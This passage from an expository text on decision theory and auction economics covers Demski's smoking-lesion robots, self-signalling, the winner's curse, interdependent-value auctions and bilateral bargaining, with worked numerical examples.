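Suppose first that the robots follow causal decision theory. Each type then does what is best for it. A robot's belief module assigns a 50% chance to destruction whatever the robot does. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. For the other type, smoking is worth −51 and abstaining is worth −50, so it abstains.

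Evidential robots need the probability of destruction given each act, which depends on how often each type smokes. Demski assumes that every robot tries an act at random with a small probability ε, so both acts always have nonzero probability. Robots that are not smoke-lovers smoke only in these random trials. If smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would be no evidence of type. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and would start to smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would make destruction almost certain and abstaining would make survival almost certain. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, and would stop smoking.

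The equilibrium lies in between. A smoke-lover is indifferent when the 10 it gains from smoking offsets the increase in its expected loss from destruction. Since destruction costs 100, smoking must raise the probability of being a smoke-lover by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%. If smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others, a robot that smokes is a smoke-lover with probability k/(k + 1), which equals 0.6 when k = 1.5. Smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50. Almost all robots of both types abstain, so abstaining leaves the probability near 50% and is also worth about −50. The others smoke with probability ε, so smoke-lovers smoke with probability 1.5ε. Demski suggests that a little noise in smoke-lovers' calculations could produce this slight excess over ε.

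Commenters on the post derived the general case. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, then smoking must raise the probability from n to n + 0.1, so

$$\frac{kn}{kn+1-n}=n+0.1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k=1+\frac{1}{9n-10n^2}.$$

This works only for n below 0.9, because above that smoking would have to raise the probability past 1. When n is above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which is often enough for abstaining to become good news. If 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, that probability is about 53%.

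With equal numbers of the two types, evidential smoke-lovers almost never smoke, and so almost always end up with −100 instead of −90. They give up 10 to avoid learning that they are smoke-lovers, which is true whether or not they smoke. Evidential robots of the other type can also choose actions for the evidence they provide. If smoke-lovers smoked less than about 96% as often as the others, smoking would be evidence of not being a smoke-lover, and the other robots would smoke to get that evidence, even though they lose 1 by smoking.

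Demski thinks it would make no difference if the robots chose a policy when they first started running instead of choosing act by act, because a new robot is already as ignorant of its type as it could usefully be. A commenter suggested that the robots could all decide to become causal agents that consult their true utility functions. The reply was that a robot that does not love smoking wouldn't know this when choosing its policy. It would count the chance that its successor smokes as a drawback, so it would rather explicitly write a dislike of smoking into the successor, but that choice would itself be evidence of its type.

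### Two modules with different information

Another commenter changed the payoffs so that causal decision theory does badly. In this variant, a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it and −90 if he doesn't, because survivors become very sick. The other type gets −100 from smoking in either case. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot, and no robot cares whether it survives. The hunter still destroys all smoke-lovers and no other robots, so a smoke-lover that smokes would get 10.

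A causal smoke-lover puts the chance of destruction at one half, so it values smoking at ½ × 10 + ½ × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will certainly destroy it. It values smoking at 10 and smokes. This result depends on what the evidential robot believes about the other robots. With Demski's random trials, there is also a stable population in which no robot smokes deliberately. Smoking then gives no evidence of a robot's type, so evidential smoke-lovers value it at −40, like causal ones. They would start to smoke only if more than 90% of smokers were smoke-lovers.

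The commenter traced both examples to a fault in the robots' calculations. When a smoke-lover calculates the value of smoking, it gives some probability to being the other type. But it evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. The probabilities come from a module that does not know the robot's type, while the utilities come from one that depends on it. A consistent calculation would use each type's own utility function in the case where the robot is that type:

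$$E[U\mid a]=P(L\mid a)\,E[U_L\mid L,a]+P(N\mid a)\,E[U_N\mid N,a],$$

where L stands for being a smoke-lover and N for being the other type. Both types would then get the same answer, so an act would no longer reveal a robot's type, and causal and evidential theory would agree.

This is the averaged utility function from Ana's solitary dinner, and it again needs a common unit for the two candidates. It also discards information. In Demski's example, the average value of smoking is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5, so every robot smokes, including those that dislike it. In the variant, the average is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45, so every robot abstains, and the smoke-lovers miss a gain of 10.

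A third commenter denied that causal theory does badly in the variant, and offered a story with almost the same payoffs. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds, which they value at 10, but gives evil people a lifelong itch, which they value at -100. People don't know whether they are good or evil. A good person who thinks she has an even chance of being evil should surely leave the sword alone, as causal theory recommends. On these payoffs, she should take it only if she is more than 90% confident that she is good. The example rules out any tickle, such as a warm glow at the thought of heroism, from which she could infer that she is good.

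Demski tried a rule meant to handle both examples. For each act, the robot updates on having chosen it, then uses those updated beliefs to calculate how much better the act is than its alternative. In the original case, a smoke-lover finds that smoking gains 10 and abstaining loses 10, so it smokes. In the variant, smoking also gains 10, but the commenter who had proposed the variant calculated that abstaining gains 90 − 100P, where P is the probability that a robot which abstains is a smoke-lover. That is more than 10 whenever P is below 0.8, and P is at most one half here, so the robot abstains. Demski conceded the point.

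### Acting on facts one does not know

Isaacs and Levinstein instead propose that an agent should calculate expected utility with the probabilities she would have if she took her actual beliefs, utilities and available acts as given, even if she does not know what these are. They call such theories *self-confident*, and there are causal and evidential versions. They do not discuss Demski's robots, but under their rule a smoke-lover's choosing module would use the probability of destruction given a smoke-lover's utility function, which is 1.

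| | Smoke-lover, original case | Other robot, original case | Smoke-lover, variant | Other robot, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | smokes | abstains | abstains | abstains |
| Evidential theory | almost always abstains | abstains | smokes if other smoke-lovers do | abstains |
| Averaging the two utility functions | smokes | smokes | abstains | abstains |
| Self-confident theory, either version | smokes | abstains | smokes | abstains |

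Only the last rule gives every robot the better outcome in both cases. Its main support is what Isaacs and Levinstein call Anti-Futility, the principle that a rational agent will not choose an option that must turn out worse than another, given the beliefs, utilities and options she actually has. A smoke-lover that abstains in Demski's example violates this principle, because abstaining gives a robot with its utilities −100 and smoking would give −90.

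They also appeal to Good's theorem, which explains why Ana's free spoonful was worth having. The theorem doesn't require the agent to learn the result of the observation herself, as long as her choice responds to it. Its proof assumes that the agent's acts are independent of the facts she is unsure of, and this assumption fails for evidential robots, whose acts are evidence of their type. Followers of evidential theory will sometimes even pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein treat this as a fault in evidential theory, not a reason to prefer the less informed probabilities.

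The obvious objection is that advice is not much use to an agent who can't tell what the advice is. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that a self-confident agent would bet her life against a nickel on the true description of her utilities, even though she might expect to lose the bet and die. They reply that ordinary decision theory has the same weakness in a milder form. If Ana is unsure of her utilities, she can't work out which act maximises her expected utility either.

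The self-confident advice is sometimes easier to follow. In their version of the lesion story, Susan knows she would rather smoke than not, but is unsure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is convinced that one of these two preferences goes with a condition that causes cancer. Accepting a Camel would be some evidence that she prefers Camels. The self-confident rule lets her reason by cases. Whichever brand she prefers, once she takes that preference as given, smoking the Camel gives her no further evidence about cancer. So she should smoke it, and she can work this out without knowing which brand she prefers.

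The sword example is still a good objection if the question is how someone should reason from what she knows, but it is weaker if the question is how to build a robot. The choosing module already contains the utility function, so its designer could use that function to select the probabilities too. Demski calls the robots "simply a bad agent design", but thinks they are not an unrealistic extrapolation of 2017 AI systems, nor a particularly bad model of one way people fail to know their values.

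A commenter looked for an example that did not depend on bad design. In it, an agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent can first calculate whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that an evidential agent might skip the calculation, because it would take its decision to try as a sign that it had already calculated a 99% chance. Someone replied that the agent would also take into account that it had not done the calculation, and the commenter later agreed that the example rested on a confusion. The clearest examples so far are those in which one part of the agent has information that another part cannot get.

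### Signalling to oneself

People may be divided in a similar way. The behavioural economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a theory of *self-signalling* in which a person's motives affect her choices, but she has to infer those motives from what she does. An act then gives her utility from its ordinary results and also what they call diagnostic utility, which comes from what the act reveals to her about herself.

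Suppose Ana is as likely to be generous as selfish and does not know which. Giving to charity is worth 2 to her if she is generous and −4 if she is selfish. She also enjoys thinking well of herself, which is worth 6 times the probability that she is generous. If only generous people gave, a selfish Ana would gain 6 in self-esteem by giving and lose 4, so she would give too. But if all selfish people gave, a gift would leave the probability at 1/2, which is worth only 3, so she would not give. In equilibrium, half of selfish people give. A gift then raises the probability of being generous to 2/3, which is worth 4 and exactly offsets a selfish giver's loss, while someone who doesn't give learns that she is selfish.

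As in Demski's equilibrium, what an act reveals offsets its direct value for one type. But Ana's gift causes her to think better of herself, whereas abstaining does nothing to save a smoke-lover. A causal decision theorist who cares about her self-esteem could therefore signal to herself without making a mistake. However, she cannot expect her opinion of herself to improve on average. In the example, three people in four give and believe they are generous with probability 2/3, while the rest know that they are selfish, so the average probability is still one half.

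Memory plays a larger role in Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's models. If Ana will later remember that she gave but not exactly why, her choice now can influence what she later believes about herself. That belief can matter even if she takes no pleasure in it. For example, someone who remembers keeping to her diet may infer that she has willpower and find another attempt worthwhile. Ana may therefore know her motives perfectly well today but have to infer them later from what she remembers doing.

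An experiment published in 1984 by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky closely resembles the smoking lesion. They asked 38 students to keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. After some exercise, the students were told that there are two types of heart, one of which is associated with a longer life. Half were led to believe that people with the healthier type tolerate cold water better after exercise, and half that they tolerate it worse. In a second trial, the first group tended to keep their arms in the water longer than before and the second group tended to take them out sooner, although neither could change their type of heart by doing so. Only nine of the 38 said they had deliberately tried to change their time.

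Many students seem to have acted to get good news about their health, without admitting it. But what they heard about exercise and cold may have changed how much pain they expected and therefore felt. They may also have wanted to look healthy to the experimenters, or to behave as they thought the experimenters expected. Their denials don't settle the matter, because a student who knew what she was doing might be embarrassed to say so. The experiment shows how an act might serve as a signal to oneself, but it concerns a trait of the body, so it doesn't show that people learn their preferences this way.

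### Misreading one's own motives

Self-signalling models usually assume that people interpret their own behaviour correctly. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agent holds a fixed, flattering view of his motives and explains away any behaviour that doesn't fit it. He remembers his past acts but not the information he had when he chose them. Unlike Bodner and Prelec's agent, he does not choose an act to influence what he will later believe.

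One of their examples is a student who goes to too many parties because he gives too little weight to the future. Let κ be the future cost of one more unit of partying. The student multiplies this cost by β when he decides, but believes that he multiplies it by a larger number β̃. How much he expects to enjoy a party depends partly on how much fun he thinks parties are in general, with weight l, and partly on a signal about the party at hand, with weight 1 − l. Looking back, he remembers partying more than someone with weight β̃ would have done on the signals he actually received. He concludes that the signals must have been better than they were. In the long run he overestimates how much fun parties are by

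$$\frac{(\tilde\beta-\beta)\,\kappa}{1-l}.$$

Suppose κ is 10, and the student gives the future a weight of 0.6 but thinks he gives it 0.8. At first, one more unit of partying looks better to him by 2 than it would to the person he believes he is. If l is one half, he comes to overestimate the fun of parties by 4. Half of that overestimate goes into each later decision, so the gap grows from 2 to 4, and he now parties too much even by the standards of his impatient self.

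He also predicts his own behaviour perfectly, because he overestimates his liking for parties and his patience by amounts that exactly cancel. His behaviour reveals neither mistake until his incentives change. If the future cost rises from 10 to 20, he expects the appeal of a party to fall by 8, but it falls by only 6. Heidhues and colleagues cite a study of payday-loan borrowers by Hunt Allcott and others as evidence for this pattern. They argue that the model explains experienced borrowers' behaviour better than true self-knowledge does, and note that the borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives.

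More observations of the same kind can't correct an agent with this problem. Demski's robots are uncertain of their type but interpret the evidence correctly, whereas the student has plenty of evidence but uses the wrong likelihood. Heidhues and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an employer who sincerely believes he is unprejudiced. He keeps turning down applicants from one group, explains this to himself by concluding that they are less deserving, and then treats them worse than he would if he admitted his prejudice.

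Direct experience can also mislead people about their tastes. Kareem Haggag and colleagues made some people thirstier than others before everyone tried a new drink, and the thirstier group wanted more of it on later occasions. They seem to have mistaken the effect of thirst for a lasting preference.

### An audience that isn't oneself

Suppose Ana gives to charity to impress Ben. If she values his good opinion as much as she valued her own in the earlier example, the equilibrium is the same. Generous people give, half of the selfish people give, and Ben believes that a giver is generous with probability 2/3. But here Ana knows from the start whether she is generous, so her gift gives evidence about her θ to Ben but not to her. The same is true of someone who builds a reputation with a business partner.

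Ana can hide a selfish motive from Ben simply by not mentioning it. To hide it from herself, she must either be unaware of it when she gives or forget it afterwards. If Ben could not see the gift, a selfish Ana who cared only about his opinion would keep her money, but one who was signalling to herself would still have a reason to give. Anonymous gifts don't prove that people signal to themselves, since a generous person would make them too. When Ben can see the gift, he can ask Ana why she made it, and she will know the answer even if she doesn't tell him the truth.

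## Auctions: when other bidders know what the prize is worth to me

Clara's opinion of the spicy dish helped Ana because their tastes were similar, and Clara had no reason to keep it to herself. A rival bidder might have a reason to withhold what they know. Suppose Ana and Ben bid against each other for a lot of two bottles of wine. They enjoy any given wine equally, but Ana has tasted only the first wine and Ben only the second. Each knows something about what the lot is worth to the other, and neither wants to share it before the sale.

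Their values are *interdependent*, because each has information about what the prize is worth to the other. If Ben knew nothing relevant to how much Ana would enjoy the prize, her values would be private, as they were when she dined alone. The wine has a *common value*, meaning that it is worth the same to everyone. In its account of the work that won Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) notes that most real auctions have both private and common elements. For example, someone who buys a painting may enjoy looking at it and also hope to resell it.

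In many standard examples, the bidders are unsure of a fact, such as how much oil lies under a tract of seabed. The same theory also covers bidders who are unsure of their own tastes.

### When the average is enough

In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Vickrey proposed this rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Suppose Ana is bidding against Ben and knows that the lot is worth $80 to her. Bidding $100 instead of $80 changes her result only if Ben bids between $80 and $100, in which case she wins and overpays. Bidding $60 changes her result only if Ben bids between $60 and $80, in which case she loses a lot she could have bought for less than $80. Bidding $80 is at least as good as any other bid whatever Ben does, so she doesn't need to form beliefs about him.

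Now suppose she is unsure of her value. She has tried the first bottle and values it at x, a number between 0 and 1. The second comes from a new vineyard, and nobody at the auction knows anything about it. On average it will be worth ½ to her. She can learn nothing about that bottle from Ben's bid, so at any price p, winning is worth x + ½ − p to her on average. If she is neutral towards risk, she should bid x + ½, by the same argument as for the $80. If she dislikes risk, she will bid less, by an amount that still does not depend on Ben.

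### When winning is bad news

In the earlier case where Ben has tried the second bottle, he values it at y, and the lot is worth x + y to both of them. x and y are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ana knows only x and Ben knows only y. Each is as uncertain about the other bottle as Ana was about the bottle from the new vineyard, so it may seem that each should again add ½ to the value of the bottle they know.

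If both do this, Ana wins when y is less than x, and she pays y + ½. Her profit is

$$(x+y)-\left(y+\tfrac12\right)=x-\tfrac12,$$

which is a loss whenever x is below ½. Say her bottle is worth 0.2. She bids 0.7 and wins only if Ben's bottle is worth less than 0.2. In those cases it is worth 0.1 on average, not ½, so the lot is worth 0.3 and she pays 0.6.

If Ben bids 2y, Ana's best bid is 2x. When she wins, she pays 2y for a lot worth x + y and gains x − y, so she wants to win only when y is less than x, and a bid of 2x ensures this. By the same reasoning, 2y is Ben's best reply to 2x, so the two bids are in equilibrium. Avery and Kagel (1997), in *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, point out that neither bidder would want to change such a bid even after learning the result. The winner has paid less than the lot is worth, and the loser could have won only by paying more than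 it is worth.

The *winner's curse* is the loss that bidders suffer when they ignore what winning implies about the prize. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, note that many theorists instead use the term for the gap between the prize's average value and its average value given that one has won, which exists even for bidders who allow for it perfectly. In the wine auction, bidders who add ½ still make an average profit of 1/12 each, because those with good bottles gain more than those with poor bottles lose. But they would make 1/6 each if they both followed the equilibrium, and the seller gets the difference.

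Unlike the $80 bid, a bid of 2x is best only against some of Ben's strategies. If Ben bids ½ more than the value of his bottle, Ana gains x − ½ from winning, whatever his bottle is worth. She should then outbid him at any price if x is above ½ and stay out if it is below. There are also lopsided equilibria. If Ana bids 4x and Ben bids 4y/3, neither can do better by changing strategy.

A small asymmetry between the bidders can therefore have a large effect. Suppose everyone knows that the lot is worth an extra K to Ana, who collects the labels. With private values, she would raise her bid by K. With the shared value x + y, she wins every time in any equilibrium where bids rise continuously with the bidders' information and she wins at least sometimes. If she also sometimes lost, there would be some x and y at which both bid the same amount b. Ana would want to bid more if b were below x +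 y + K, and Ben would want to bid less if b were above x + y. Since K is positive, at least one of these is true for any b, so such a tie can't happen in equilibrium.

Avery and Kagel tested this prediction with x and y between $1 and $4 and an advantage of $1. In equilibrium, the favoured bidder should bid at least $3 more than her opponent would on the same information. The actual difference was only slightly above $1. The other bidders bid much too aggressively and lost money on average.

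The two wine auctions show that, if bidders can't investigate further before they bid, a bidder's uncertainty about her own value changes how she should bid only when her rivals' behaviour is evidence about that value. Correlation between the bidders' values is not enough. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) studies bidders who each know their own value exactly, although a high value for one makes high values for the others more likely. Each bidder can therefore use her own value to forecast how the others will bid. In a *first-price auction*, in which the winner pays her own bid, this forecast affects how much she should offer, but she learns nothing from her rivals' bids about what the prize is worth to her.

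### The general rule

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, cover all these cases with one model. Each bidder i has an estimate X_i, and the prize is worth V_i to her. This value may depend on her own estimate, on everyone else's, and on facts that no bidder has observed. The estimates and the other facts are *affiliated*, which roughly means that high values of some make high values of the others more likely. The bidders are neutral towards risk and in symmetric positions. Let Y₁ be the highest estimate among bidder 1's rivals, and let

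$$v(x,y)=E[V_1\mid X_1=x,\;Y_1=y].$$

In a second-price auction it is then an equilibrium for every bidder to bid

$$b^*(x)=v(x,x).$$

She bids v(x, x), which is what the prize would be worth to her on average if her strongest rival's estimate were the same as her own estimate, x. To see why, suppose the rival's estimate is y, so the price is v(y, y). If she wins, she gains v(x, y) − v(y, y), which is positive when x is above y and negative when x is below y. Her bid is x if she knows her own value, x + ½ if nobody knows anything about the second bottle, and 2x if Ben has tried it.

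Bidders can learn more from each other in an open auction. Suppose the lot has three bottles, and Clara has tried the third. The auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder remains. In equilibrium, the first bidder to leave drops out when the price reaches three times the value of her own bottle. If Clara leaves at 0.6, Ana and Ben can infer that her bottle is worth 0.2. If Ana's own bottle is worth 0.5, she will stay in until the price reaches 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. If Clara had left at 1.2, Ana would have stayed until 1.4. In a sealed second-price auction, Ana would have bid 1.25 without knowing what Clara's bottle was worth.

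When bidders have independent private values, all the common auction formats bring the seller the same average price. Milgrom and Weber show that in their general model, the ascending auction yields at least as much on average as the sealed second-price auction, which yields at least as much as the first-price auction. The seller also does best on average by committing to publish everything she knows about the prize, favourable or not. The higher-yielding formats and publication both make the price depend more on information other than the winner's own. Since that information tends to be favourable when the winner's estimate is high, the winner's payment rises faster with her estimate and leaves her less profit. The three-bottle example is a borderline case, in which the average price is the same in both formats because the bottles are independent.

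### Jars of coins

The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil industry. In 1971 the petroleum engineers Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell claimed that companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases because the winner was usually the firm that had most overestimated the tract's value. Many economists doubted that firms would repeat such an expensive mistake. The question remains open after studies of lease sale records. Average profits were negative on early tracts with seven or more bidders, but most tracts attracted fewer than six, so firms may have allowed for the curse but underestimated how many rivals they would face.

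*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the first experiment to demonstrate the effect. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four jars in separate first-price auctions. The jars held 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips that the experimenters valued at four cents each, and 400 small ones valued at two cents each. Each jar was worth $8, but the students did not know this. For each jar, they wrote down a bid, a best estimate of its value and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. The closest estimate won a $2 prize. The experimenters told them they were bidding against a group of between 4 and 26 people, and gave no results until the end.

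On average, the students estimated that a jar was worth $5.13, when its real value was $8. But the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average. The average winning bid exceeded $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions. Students barely adjusted their bids for the things that make the winner's curse worse. A student whose 90% range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less, and the number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids.

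The experiment shows how easily inexperienced people overbid, but the size of the loss is less reliable because a handful of extremely high bids strongly affected the average. The students also saw no results between auctions, so they had no chance to learn from their losses.

### Auctions with practice

John Kagel and Dan Levin gave bidders that chance. In their design, the experimenter draws the value of the prize at random from a range that everyone knows. Each bidder then receives an estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of the true value. The bidders bid in a series of first-price auctions, and after each one they see all the bids and estimates, the true value and the winner's profit. They start with some cash, and anyone who runs out has to stop.

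In this design, the highest of n estimates is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, ignoring true values close to the ends of the range. If estimates can be off by up to $30, the highest of four is $18 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $22.50 too high. A bidder should subtract at least this much from their estimate to break even, and somewhat more to make a profit.

Inexperienced bidders often bid too much, even after two or three practice rounds. In their first nine auctions, winners lost an average of $2.57, whereas they would have gained $1.90 in equilibrium. About 82% of winning bids were so high that the bidder should have expected a loss, and 40% of participants went bankrupt.

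Bidders who had taken part in an earlier experiment did better. In groups of three or four, they made an average of $4.32 per auction, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $7.48. But in groups of six or seven, the same people lost an average of 54 cents per auction, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.82. They bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, although winning against more rivals is stronger evidence of having overestimated the prize. They seem to have learned how much to bid in a small group without learning the reason for bidding that amount.

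Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, also tested the effect of publishing information by announcing the lowest estimate to all bidders. In small groups this raised the seller's revenue, but by only 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction instead of raising it by the predicted $1.78. Kagel and Levin attribute the drop to the announcement showing bidders that they had been too optimistic. If so, publishing information may benefit a seller only when bidders already allow for the winner's curse.

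Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that high bids might be rational in these experiments, because participants could lose no more than their cash balance. Kagel and Levin replied that the balances were nearly always large enough to make overbidding unprofitable. They added that limited losses should encourage overbidding more in small groups than in large ones, but people overbid more in large groups. Barry Lind and Charles Plott then let people earn money in other auctions at the same time and made them work off any remaining debts. The winner's curse largely persisted, so limited losses explain little of the result. But Lind and Plott also found that bids were closer to the equilibrium than to those of a completely naive bidder, so most people probably make some allowance for what winning implies about the prize's value, but too little.

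Some laboratory auctions closely resemble the wine auction. In *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, Holt and Sherman (2000) told each bidder one of the independent components that made up the prize's value, and their bidders also suffered the winner's curse. In *Second-Price Common Value Auctions with Uncertainty*, Brocas, Carrillo and Castro divided the value into a part that neither bidder knew, parts that only one bidder knew and a part that both knew. Their subjects reacted too weakly to what they knew and overbid in every auction, by more than the standard winner's curse would explain. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), by contrast, bidders who knew what an asset would pay but not how likely it was to pay bid less than in equilibrium, and winners suffered less from the curse.

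### Paying to find out one's own value

Suppose now that values are private but Ana can pay 1 to taste the wine before bidding. The wine is worth 10 to her if she likes it and nothing if she doesn't, with equal chances. If she bids without tasting, she should bid 5.

Whether she should taste the wine depends on Ben's bid, even though he knows nothing about her palate. If he bids 1, she gains 4 on average without tasting. If she tastes, she wins only if she likes the wine, so her average gain is ½ × 9 − 1 = 3.5. If he bids 5, she gains nothing on average without tasting and 1.5 with it. If he bids 9, the tasting costs more than she can expect to gain from it. She should taste only when his bid is between 2 and 8.

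*Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* studies bidders who have to use computing time to work out their own valuations. A haulage company, for example, may have to plan its routes before it knows what a delivery contract is worth. Larson and Sandholm treat the choice of what to compute as part of each bidder's strategy. In a second-price auction, a bidder who has stopped computing should still bid her expected value. But she no longer has a strategy for both computing and bidding that is best whatever the others do, and she may want to use some of her computing time to work out a rival's valuation, which Larson and Sandholm call *strategic deliberation*.

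The bidders may even have to coordinate. Suppose Ben is in the same position as Ana, with tastes independent of hers and the same cost of tasting.

| | Ben tastes | Ben does not taste |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tastes | Ana 1.5, Ben 1.5 | Ana 1.5, Ben 2.5 |
| Ana does not taste | Ana 2.5, Ben 1.5 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If neither tastes the wine, both bid 5 and neither makes a profit. If Ben tastes it, Ana does better not tasting, because she gets the wine for free whenever he dislikes it. So in equilibrium, either exactly one of them tastes or each tastes with probability 0.6.

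Introspection is rarely perfect, and one glass may mislead Ana. If her impression is right four times in five, she should bid 8 after a good impression and 2 after a bad one. If Ben hasn't tasted and bids 5, a glass is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 2.5 for a perfect test. If a glass costs 1, there are again equilibria in which just one of them tastes, but if they randomise, each tastes with probability only 1/3. If it costs 2, neither tastes, although one of them would have paid that much for a perfect test.

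In an ascending auction, Ana can watch the bidding before she decides whether to taste. With the perfect test, she has no reason to taste before the price reaches 2, and if Ben drops out earlier, she saves the cost of tasting. *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty Over One's Own Private Value in Auctions* uses this kind of uncertainty to explain why people raise their limits during an auction. It also offers an explanation of *sniping*, the flurry of bids just before an online auction closes. A bidder who waits until the last moment avoids prompting rivals to find out how much they themselves want the prize.

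Changing the rules of the sale does not entirely solve the problem. Larson and Sandholm prove in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that when the outcome depends on what the participants do, the rules can't prevent strategic deliberation unless they do the deliberating for the participants or let them mislead one another about their preferences.

### Giving the prize to the person who values it most

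An auction is *efficient* if the prize goes to the person who values it most. When there are many possible outcomes, such as different ways of dividing up several prizes, the efficient one has the highest total value to everyone. With private values, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* achieves this. Each participant reports what every outcome is worth to her, and the mechanism picks the outcome a with the highest reported total. Each then pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. If her true values are v_i and the others report r_j, her payoff is

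$$v_i(a)+\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(a)-\max_{a'}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(a').$$

Her report can't affect the last term. If she reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises the sum of the first two terms, so she can't do better by lying, whatever the others report. With a single prize, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If she is unsure of her private values, she can report their averages, as she did with the bottle from the new vineyard.

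This argument fails with interdependent values, because what the prize is worth to Ben depends on something only Ana knows. The mechanism can often be repaired if each bidder's information is a single number. In the two-bottle auction, the auctioneer can ask the bidders for x and y, give the lot to the person with the better bottle and charge the winner twice the value of the other bottle. Telling the truth is then each bidder's best reply if the other is truthful, but no longer their best reply to every report. Chung and Ely (2019) note that the repaired mechanisms have many other equilibria, most of them inefficient.

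Even with one number per person, the repair works only if better news about the prize strengthens the efficiency case for giving it to the bidder who has that news. Suppose Ana alone knows the quality q of a prize, which is worth q + ½ to her and 2q to Ben. Efficiency requires that she get the prize when q is below ½ and Ben get it when q is above ½. But if a payment is enough to make Ana give up a good prize, she would be even more willing to give up a bad one for it, so no payment can produce the efficient outcome.

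Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that the problem is far more serious when a bidder's information has more than one dimension. Suppose the wine comes from the village where Ana grew up, which adds t to its value for her alone, and Ben has a sentimental reason worth s to him. The lot is then worth t + x + y to Ana and s + x + y to Ben, so she should get it exactly when t is greater than s. But her willingness to pay depends on t and x only through their sum, so she has the same incentives to make any given report when t = 0.6 and x = 0.2 as when t = 0.2 and x = 0.6. If s is 0.4, she should win in the first case and lose in the second. The mechanism could make her indifferent between reporting the first case and reporting the second at a few values of t + x, but not at every value.

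Jehiel and Moldovanu's general condition is that the rate at which one piece of information substitutes for another must be the same for the bidder as for society. For Ana, a little more x makes up for a little less t, but x does not affect which choice is efficient. When information has several dimensions, the condition holds only in exceptional cases, such as when values are private or satisfy a particular symmetry. When it fails, no mechanism of this kind can guarantee an efficient outcome in equilibrium, whatever payments the designer sets.

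The theorem doesn't imply that the losses are large. *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* reports experiments with first-price auctions in which bidders had both kinds of information. Some suffered from the winner's curse, but they weighed the two kinds roughly as rational bidders would, and efficiency was close to the level theory predicts. Efficiency rose when there were more bidders or less uncertainty about the common part. Publishing information about the common part also raised it, though less than predicted.

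## Buyer and seller: bargaining before and after each knows its own value

With private values, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism gives a prize to the person who values it most, but if one participant already owns the prize, somebody has to subsidize the mechanism. Suppose Ben wants to buy Ana's piano, which is worth b to him and s to her, in thousands of dollars. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale creates a gain of b − s, so it is worthwhile whenever b is above s. If Ana and Ben traded exactly when a sale was worthwhile, together they would gain 1/6 on average, or about $167. Whether they can do so depends on when each of them learns their own value for the piano.

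### Why both sides shade their offers

Suppose first that Ana and Ben each know what the piano is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Both write down a price. If Ben's price is at least as high as Ana's, he buys the piano at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, Ana keeps it.

Suppose the piano is worth 0.8 to Ben and he expects Ana to write down exactly s. If he offers p, he buys whenever s is below p and pays ¾p on average, so he expects to gain p(0.8 − ¾p). He expects to gain 0.16 if he honestly offers 0.8, but 0.21 if he offers 0.53, because the lower price more than makes up for the purchases he misses. Ana has the same reason to ask for more than s.

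Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which Ben offers ⅔b + 1/12 and Ana asks for ⅔s + ¼. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.6, he offers 0.617, she asks for 0.65, and they miss a gain of 0.2. They trade only when b exceeds s by at least ¼. Writing d for the difference b − s, which has density 1 − d when it is positive, their expected gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d=\frac{9}{64}\approx 0.141.$$

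The buyer and seller make only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades but get 84% of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other bargaining rules would give Ana and Ben a higher expected gain without outside money, as long as each can refuse to take part after learning their own value. Many rules do worse. For example, if Ana names a price that Ben must take or leave, she should ask for (1 + s)/2, and the expected gain is 1/8. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) compares a seller in this position to a monopolist, who gives up some sales to get a better price on the rest.

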